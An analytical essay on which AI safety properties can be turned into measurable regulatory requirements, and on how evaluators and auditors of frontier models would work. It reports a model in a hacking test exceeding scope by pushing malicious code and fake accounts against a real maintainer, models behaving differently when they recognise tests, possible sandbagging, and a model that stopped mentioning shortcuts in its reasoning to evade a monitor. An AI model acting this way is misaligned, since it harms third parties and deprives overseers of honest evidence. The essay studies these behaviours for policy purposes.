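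Larsen and colleagues considered some of these objections two days before Kaplan's reply. They agreed that a lasting slowdown would need more than a perplexity limit, and thought existing models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But they argued that an incomplete limit would still gain time, and that companies could add to it once they had a working standard.

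Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica similarly plans to watch AI's share of the work of building new models and whether monitoring improves. These measures are more closely related than loss to the dangers that worry people, but each would need its own test environment, and developers don't yet agree on one for any of them.

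Perplexity may be more useful for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which are safe. Regulators already use training compute for this, but perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more compute. A model whose perplexity fell below a set value could be required to pass the safeguard and capability tests before release, and other triggers could cover models that had improved mainly through reinforcement learning.

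## Which AI safety properties resist measurable requirements, and why?

A limit on how often safeguards fail can work because an evaluator can send thousands of requests and count the harmful answers. Some of the properties people most want from frontier AI can't be measured this way. Good intentions have no agreed unit of measurement, and a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion hours of use won't appear in any practical test. For other properties that look easy to count, the count becomes much less informative once the model recognises the test or the developer trains for it.

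### Models that recognise the test

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

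Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the code, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

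Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements in place. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four statements to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" prevented the attack in most runs, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25. An evaluator who only asked the model questions would have judged it much safer than it was.

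AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, repeating each exercise several times for most models, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
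| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to raise the possibility that AISI was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes a low score hard to read because the score mixes two kinds of run:

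observed rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. The test will measure an attack rate of about 59% if the model recognises 2% of tests, but only 6% if it recognises 90%. The model would be equally dangerous in real use in both cases.

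If test awareness alone explained the fall from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests. That is a demanding assumption, so some of the improvement is probably real, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the better results.

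Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have zeros in the table, but their reasoning for holding back differed. Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have gone ahead. OpenAI's two more recent models went ahead with an attack in 7% and 32% of runs.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. If it attacked because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the 32% overstates the danger. AISI still advises evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, since models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they aren't. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

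A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately underperform, scoring worse than it could. This would do the most damage to tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring, because a model that deliberately failed a hacking test would look the same as one that couldn't hack. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness under a single heading in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

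The best reply is to require consistency. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated. An evaluator could run each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and a rule could cap the difference in misbehaviour. Researchers used a similar comparison to expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests.

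It is difficult to produce a simulation that the model takes for real. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model too often recognized that it was in a simulation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". A requirement for invariance would therefore be well defined, but evaluators might be unable to check it for the models that matter most.

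### Training to the test

A developer can improve a model's score without making the model much safer. Anthropic has published unusually clear evidence of this from its own work. Its researchers had a set of fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to see which made it behave better.

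| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but with answers that more often explain the ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

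The models in the last two rows would get the same score under a performance requirement. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. The model trained to give advice did better in the audits as well as on the test, although its training data resembled the test much less and contained a twenty-eighth as much text.

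Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. After Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

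Strengthening a car for a crash test at least makes it safer in that kind of crash, but a model trained on a fictional blackmail plot may learn only how to behave in fictional blackmail plots. One reason, given in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026), is that a model that can tell alignment training from training on ordinary tasks can learn to respect safety rules in the former but not the latter.

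Keeping the test questions secret, as in the draft safeguard rule, offers limited protection. Anthropic's researchers generated tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the test, and an outside developer could do the same once it knew roughly what evaluators were looking for.

Still, the result is encouraging in one way, because it shows that some training does carry over. A model's blackmail rate also fell from 65% to 19% after the researchers trained it on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. A standards body could reward such methods by grading models on situations unlike any in the developer's training data. It would need to see that data to identify such situations, and it would have to keep inventing new ones, since developers would train on any test it revealed.

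### Measures that spoil what they measure

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One natural requirement would be that a model's reasoning may mention cheating in no more than 1 task in 1,000. Google discovered by accident what such a rule might encourage.

In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The model then had two ways to avoid the penalty, which were to stop taking shortcuts or to stop writing about them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report:

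| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide, it took about 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. A regulator who counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

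This was a small run and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a similar run that Google used for comparison, where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

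A technology-neutral limit on bad reasoning might work only if another rule forbids developers to train on the written reasoning being measured. That second rule is a design standard, so it isn't technology-neutral.

Even that protection may be incomplete. Baum analyses a model that earns a reward for finishing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, let success be worth 10 points and getting caught cost 10. The honest route works 20% of the time, so it earns 2 points on average. Breaking the rule works 80% of the time, and the monitor catches 30% of violations:

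(0.8 × 10) − (0.3 × 10) = 5

Training will therefore favour breaking the rule. The monitor would have to catch more than 60% of violations to reverse this, and further training can lower the share it catches by teaching the model to evade it. Baum argues that similar incentives can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on, even if nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning itself.

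Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably reasoned in this way. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was simulated in 90% of its responses, although many human programmers keep such a file. In about 12%, it cited the date being 2026, although that was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the attack was acceptable.

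Reasoning like this can mislead a monitor as well as the model. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the attack, because the reasoning made it sound legitimate.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI has tracked the properties that make systems monitorable in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A standard that relied on a model's written reasoning would need an expiry date, or at least a regular check that the reasoning was still informative.

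### Failures too rare or too severe to sample

Suppose a rule allowed an AI system that runs power stations no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The limit is clearly defined, and the system might behave the same way in testing as in use, but the test would take too long to carry out. By the trial-count formula for failure-free results, an evaluator would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

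In 1993, software engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found that none worked. For example, engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement, but the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear, so establishing an extremely low failure rate would still require an impractical amount of testing.

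Another approach was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, any two would fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. An earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. Proving that a set of versions was independent enough would again take an impossibly long test. Developers who use one AI model to check another will probably face a similar problem, especially when both models learned from much the same text.

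Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident anyone should be after a system has run for *t* hours without failing. For someone who began with no idea of the failure rate, a standard calculation gives the chance that it will run for another *s* hours:

chance of no failure = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

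After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. The chance of a million more is about 1 in 1,000. A feasible test can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours only if the evaluator was already almost convinced of it for other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual reasons, such as a careful development process, a good record with similar products or a mathematical proof, and thought none of them strong enough. For example, a proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

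Aviation regulators have accepted this limit. They require catastrophic failures of a large airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as about one per billion flight hours, but they don't ask for a failure rate for software. Instead, the industry standard DO-178C grades each program by the harm its failure could cause. Programs in the most critical grade must meet 71 objectives, many of them checked by someone other than the author, while those whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26. Designers also add backups so that one fault cannot bring down the aircraft.

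Aviation, one of the most safety-conscious industries, combines a performance requirement for the aircraft with process requirements for its code. Its safety record is very good, though the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed that a wrong assumption about a hazard can pass through the whole process. Frontier AI developers can't simply copy this method. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers are expected to trace code to written requirements, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that are set by training instead of being written by engineers.

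AI evaluators often don't know how many trials they have. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

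| Basis | Apparent rate |
|---|---|
| 3 cases in 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 cases in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower even though the models were no safer, because most of the added transcripts came from tasks in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Neither rate would be a sensible basis for a limit. The rate can be high when a model has both internet access and a difficult hacking task, as in AISI's runs, where it was nine out of 43.

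One way to make progress is to split the problem:

chance of disaster = chance of reaching a dangerous situation × chance of failing once there

AISI's replays measured the second part by starting the model at the moment before the attack. Because Mythos 5 attacked so consistently, 25 runs were enough to show that the rate was high. The first part depends on how people use the model, so evidence for it has to come largely from real use. Splitting the problem also works only for dangers someone has thought of.

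The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for releasing models in stages and renewing their authorisation as evidence comes in. It notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model emerged only when the company's own staff were using it under monitoring. Staged release works well for failures that give some warning and do limited damage, but poorly for a failure that is irreversible the first time it happens.

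A regulator can also set requirements for a model's surroundings instead of the model itself. Järviniemi and colleagues call it essential to harden test environments so that a model cannot cause harm even if it tries. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a test network has any route to the internet, and the answer doesn't depend on the model's intentions. But many customers want a model because it can use the internet, send messages and change files.

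### Good intentions, control and effects on society

It is hard to decide what to measure to show that a model has good intentions. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts tests of what a model can do with alignment tests, which must determine whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. It describes alignment tests as "still nascent".

Models with different intentions can show the same good behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage in four models. We would expect this result from well-intentioned models, but also from a model that would sabotage research only in rare circumstances.

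Knowing how a developer trained a model for good behaviour isn't enough to determine the model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final-stage alignment training. The models adopted different values because the researchers had earlier trained them on different descriptions of how an AI should behave.

A regulator could limit the symptoms rather than the intentions behind them. Anthropic points out that researchers already have benchmarks and automated audits that quantify common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This is probably the most practical course for now. Two developers could agree on a limit for lies told to users without agreeing on what a model's intentions are, or whether it has any. But a limit on symptoms has all the problems described above, since a model might recognise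 the audit or have been trained for it.

Pistillo would also test separately for each skill that a long deception requires, such as recognising when people are watching. If a model lacks one of these skills, a regulator can rule out a long deception without knowing the model's goals. This gives the regulator something definite to measure, but the result is reassuring only until the model acquires the missing skill, and several recent models can already recognise tests. Once a model has all the skills, the test can't distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one with the same skills.

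Controllability can mean that a model stops when told to, that it accepts corrections, or that its operator can still shut it down after it has copied itself elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues' example of a controllability claim is that a training method produces refusals on 99% of jailbreak attempts, but a model could meet that standard and still ignore an order to stop. Each meaning could have its own test, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required one of these properties, the ability to shut a model down fully. But that ability is only useful if somebody notices the problem in time, which depends on the operator's staff and procedures as much as on the model.

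Effects on society depend even less on the model alone. A chatbot that slightly shifts its users' political opinions would matter little with 1,000 users but would be a serious concern with 500 million. The effect also depends on the law, rival products and how people adapt. ITU faced a mild version of this problem with spectrum and masts, but it could assume typical values for both and calculate the result. No one has a comparable way to calculate effects on trust in elections or the supply of entry-level jobs.

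Evaluators can still test one contributing factor at a time. For example, Google's report assesses Gemini 4 Argon for harmful manipulation, which a laboratory study can partly measure. A limit on such a factor may be worthwhile, provided nobody presents it as a limit on the effect it contributes to.

Vishwarupe and colleagues draw a related distinction between descriptive claims, such as what a model scored on a benchmark, and normative claims, such as whether it is safe enough to release. More accurate measurement can settle only descriptive claims, because normative ones also depend on how much harm is acceptable.

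### What may become measurable

The table shows which problems apply to each property. "Rare" covers failures too severe to provoke and failures too infrequent to observe.

| Property | Reacts to the test | Can be trained to the test | Measuring can spoil it | Rare | No agreed quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of a dangerous capability | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Staying within authorised limits | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – |
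| Honest written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| Very low chance of catastrophe | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Good intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Controllability | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes |
| Effects on society | – | – | – | Partly | Yes |

The obstacles in the top three rows may be temporary. Evaluators can already measure all three properties to some extent, and better simulations, training records and rules about what developers may train on would make the results more trustworthy. Controllability would also be easier to measure if standards bodies replaced it with several narrower requirements.

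Two of the other properties, the rate of very rare failures and a model's effects on society, probably can't be measured before release even in principle. Butler and Finelli's objection to testing for very rare failures is that it would take too many trials, so faster computers will help only a little. Effects on society depend partly on decisions that people haven't made yet. For both properties, a regulator has to rely on indirect evidence, limits on what the system can reach, and monitoring after release.

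Good intentions are the hardest to classify, and much depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic already uses it to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have influenced something the model did. The share of transcripts at that level, as cheema reports, has been rising:

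| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures show that awareness affected the models' behaviour, but not whether it made that behaviour better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting the direction or size of the effect. If researchers could reliably switch the awareness off and repeat the test, they could estimate how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real, which is the unknown in the equation for Mythos 5.1's score.

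Interpretability researchers might eventually find the part of a model that leads it to deceive. An evaluator might then check for deception by inspection, as ITU's evaluators checked bandwidth, instead of relying on the model's behaviour. Inspection would also help with rare failures, since an evaluator could find a fault before it caused an accident.

No one can do this reliably yet. Researchers can't be sure that a readout labelled "awareness" captures all of a model's awareness, and a developer that trained its models to produce clean readouts could make those readouts unreliable, as Google's penalty did to written reasoning. The tools may also need adapting to each kind of model, so a requirement based on them would favour designs that researchers already know how to read.

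## Who would evaluate AI systems, and how would the process have to change?

An evaluation group could check a 5G candidate with a public specification, simulation software and a few months of work, and it could publish a failing result even if the proponent objected. But an outsider who wants to test an unreleased AI model has to ask the company that built it for access. The company decides how long the access lasts, whether the evaluator can switch off the safeguards and often what the evaluator may publish.

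Models with public weights are a partial exception, because anyone with enough computing power can test them and report what they find. But by then the developer can't take the weights back. Any test before release needs the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it.

### Today's evaluators

UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Taxpayers, not developers, fund them, but they rely on developers to give them early access voluntarily.

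In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and many colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the evaluation, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and AI changes faster than they do. They propose that private organisations carry out the audits while governments set and enforce the rules for auditors, as they do for company accounts. Several contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they could benefit if the proposal were adopted.

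METR, the best-known non-profit evaluator, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot. The exercise examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. This is about as close as frontier AI has come to the IMT arrangement in which one group assesses several candidates.

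Commercial auditors are about to join them. Under the White House Accord, six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, though Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Some auditors are themselves uneasy about the arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules. But New Zealand's private building certifiers showed the risk of letting customers pick their inspectors when nobody checks the inspectors' work.

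### What METR could see

METR published three assessments of Anthropic's models within ten weeks, each on different terms. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

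| Assessment | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could edit it, though METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
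| Research speed-up, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did |

Most of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic, and METR ran only a few tests of its own. IMT groups also relied on proponents for technical details, but they could check those details against the specification.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In its October review, METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. After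 seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An IMT-style table of verdicts would list METR's answer as a yes. It would leave out the most important part of the answer, that it holds only while the models stay limited.

In the spring, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the company's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed, but later results changed its mind. By November, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold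 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Access has improved since the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now have desks, company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

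In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was free to disclose this and to publish a list of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. This is better than a secret report, but much weaker than an IMT evaluation that another group can repeat.

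Preparing for outside scrutiny can help a developer find incidents it overlooked, regardless of what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic found the transcripts of Claude's fourth break-in, which an earlier search had missed, while gathering material for METR.

### Levels of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" could describe ten days of testing or several years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

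| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and skilled fraud |
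| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and the right to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January it described level 1 as achievable and projected that level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026. It gave 2027 as a possible date for the upper levels, if someone paid for the research. Level 4 draws on methods for verifying arms treaties, because the United States and China might one day want to check each other's compliance.

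The proposal cites METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as an example of level 1. The new desks at Anthropic seem closer to level 2 in access, but auditors at level 2 are also expected to repeat some of the company's own tests.

These levels apply to a company, not just to a model. An auditor who tests only the best-known product may miss an internal model with fewer safeguards, or a filter the company loosened the following week. The proposal calls these mistakes abstraction errors. The auditor's finding is correct but covers too little to support the conclusion people draw from it.

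ITU's invitation to evaluators had no test of independence. The proposal has a long list of them:

- Lead auditors hold no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team declares any they have.
- Payment never depends on the result, and no single client provides too much of an auditor's income. Financial auditors often draw the line at 10% or 15%, but the limit might have to be higher for AI because there are so few clients.
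- People who move between developers and auditors wait for a cooling-off period.
- Contracts use standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for an easy auditor.
- At level 3 and above, the money comes from someone other than the company.

A separate body would also inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. After the Enron accounting fraud, the United States created such a body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, for financial auditors. By contrast, the six companies in the White House Accord are choosing and hiring their own auditors.

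These rules would be hard to follow strictly, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares. The proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit as long as they don't lead it.

### When several evaluators test the same model

Ten groups reported on 3GPP's main 5G design, but there are few public cases of several evaluators running the same test on the same AI model. The best examples come from the international network of government AI institutes.

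In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with public weights, in the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The first lesson the network drew was that "small methodological differences can have a large impact". It reported lessons about method instead of the test results, so readers can't tell how far apart the institutes' scores were.

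Singapore, Japan and the UK led another exercise in February 2025. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), they wanted to know whether results changed with the language of the test and whether AI graders agreed with human graders. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that plan and use tools. Three of the network's members ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

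UK AISI posted results from a joint exercise on agents that show large gaps between models and between kinds of task. One model handled about 57% of tasks safely in its best language, and the other about 35%. An earlier exercise on ordinary conversations produced pass rates as high as 99%. The AI graders often disagreed with the human graders, and the participating institutes concluded that software could not yet reliably replace people for judging agents.

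The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran into the same difficulty when they tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, without an attacker. They warned that human and automated graders may simply have different opinions about a task. One grader might see a salary figure in an email as a leak, while another thinks the recipient was entitled to it. IMT evaluators did not face this kind of disagreement when they checked whether a packet had arrived.

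Grading errors also limit how strict a requirement can be. Suppose software wrongly marks 1 in 100 harmless answers as harmful. In a test of 3,000 requests, it will raise about 30 false alarms, but the draft safeguard rule allows no failures. Specialists can recheck 30 answers in an hour. But if the software also misses some harmful answers, they have to read all 3,000 to find them.

Evaluators can agree on the facts and still disagree about how to interpret them. UK AISI and Anthropic, for example, disagree about why newer Claude models attack less often than Mythos 5. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same internal evidence and disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed. More precise instructions would help with problems of method, but probably not with disagreements like these.

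### The nine steps, adapted

An AI version of the IMT process could still use published requirements, open submission, several evaluators and public reports. The table shows one way to design the rest of the process around them.

| Step | In the IMT process | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Invitation | Call for designs and evaluators | Publish the requirements, the test methods and sample questions. Accredit evaluators before any model arrives |
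| 2. Development | Companies design as they like | The same, but without training on test questions |
| 3. Submission | Specification and self-evaluation | The finished model, its safeguards, a list of every way people can reach it, and a self-evaluation |
| 4. Evaluation | Groups simulate the design | At least three groups test the model with secret questions, in sealed environments |
| 5. Coordination | Groups exchange information | Groups first test the same public model to see how far their methods differ |
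| 6. Decision | Working Party 5D weighs the reports | A written rule settles conflicting verdicts |
| 7. Consensus | Proponents merge similar designs | Drop this step, and set the conditions for release instead |
| 8. Specification | ITU publishes the approved designs | Publish a certificate for one exact version, with an expiry date |
| 9. Implementation | Companies build networks | Monitor real use, retest after updates and suspend the certificate if necessary |

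Outsiders can't repeat an evaluation if its questions are secret, but evaluators could publish each set of questions when they retire it. Evaluators also have to keep current questions from the developer, which may be able to see everything people send to its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions, and that evaluators plant distinctive markers in them to detect whether a later model has learned the questions.

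Unlike a test on a simulated phone network, an AI test can cause real harm. The four break-ins that Anthropic reported all happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with an open connection, as was its normal practice, but has since stopped doing so, according to Anthropic. Accreditation should therefore cover how safely an evaluator runs its tests as well as how good the tests are.

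Evaluation groups should all test the same public model before any verdict depends on their methods, so that they can find out whether those methods differ. If three groups get failure rates of 2%, 2% and 9%, the third group's method is probably different. The groups should all be able to run the model themselves, so that no developer can change it between tests.

**A rule for conflicting verdicts.** ITU-R never published one. For safeguards, a vote would be a bad choice. Suppose a model has a weakness, and each of three groups has a 60% chance of finding it. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is:

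1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

The chance that at least two of them find it is about 65%, so requiring a majority would miss more than a third of the weaknesses. Accepting a single finding would miss about 6%.

Accepting one group's finding would also let a single mistaken group block a good model, a problem IMT never resolved. AI evaluators can deal with this more easily, because a group that finds a way past the safeguards can give it to the others to try the same afternoon. Any failure could therefore count once another group has reproduced it. Inconclusive reports would not count, and a model would need at least two complete ones. Under these rules, DECT-2020 NR would still have passed in 2021, because three groups endorsed it, but TSDSI's design would have needed another full evaluation.

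Rare failures are harder to reproduce. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5.1 tried to attack an outsider in 0.3% of runs, so another group would need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. For failures like this, the groups might have to judge from the original transcript.

**Retesting.** A developer can change a model's filters, tools or instructions without retraining it, and any of these changes may make it less safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that certificates lapse automatically after important changes, but notes that there is no agreed definition of an important change. A standards body could start with a crude rule that developers rerun the routine safeguard test after every change, since it is mostly automatic, and that expert teams test the system again when it gets new weights or tools.

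The reward for IMT recognition doesn't carry over to AI. Recognition helps a radio design get spectrum, but an AI company can release its model without anyone's recognition and lose little. Under the proposal, insurers could offer audited companies better terms, and governments could refuse to buy unaudited systems. Both incentives would help with products for business, but a company that sells mainly to the public might not care about them, so compulsory testing would still need a law.

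### Five years and ten working days

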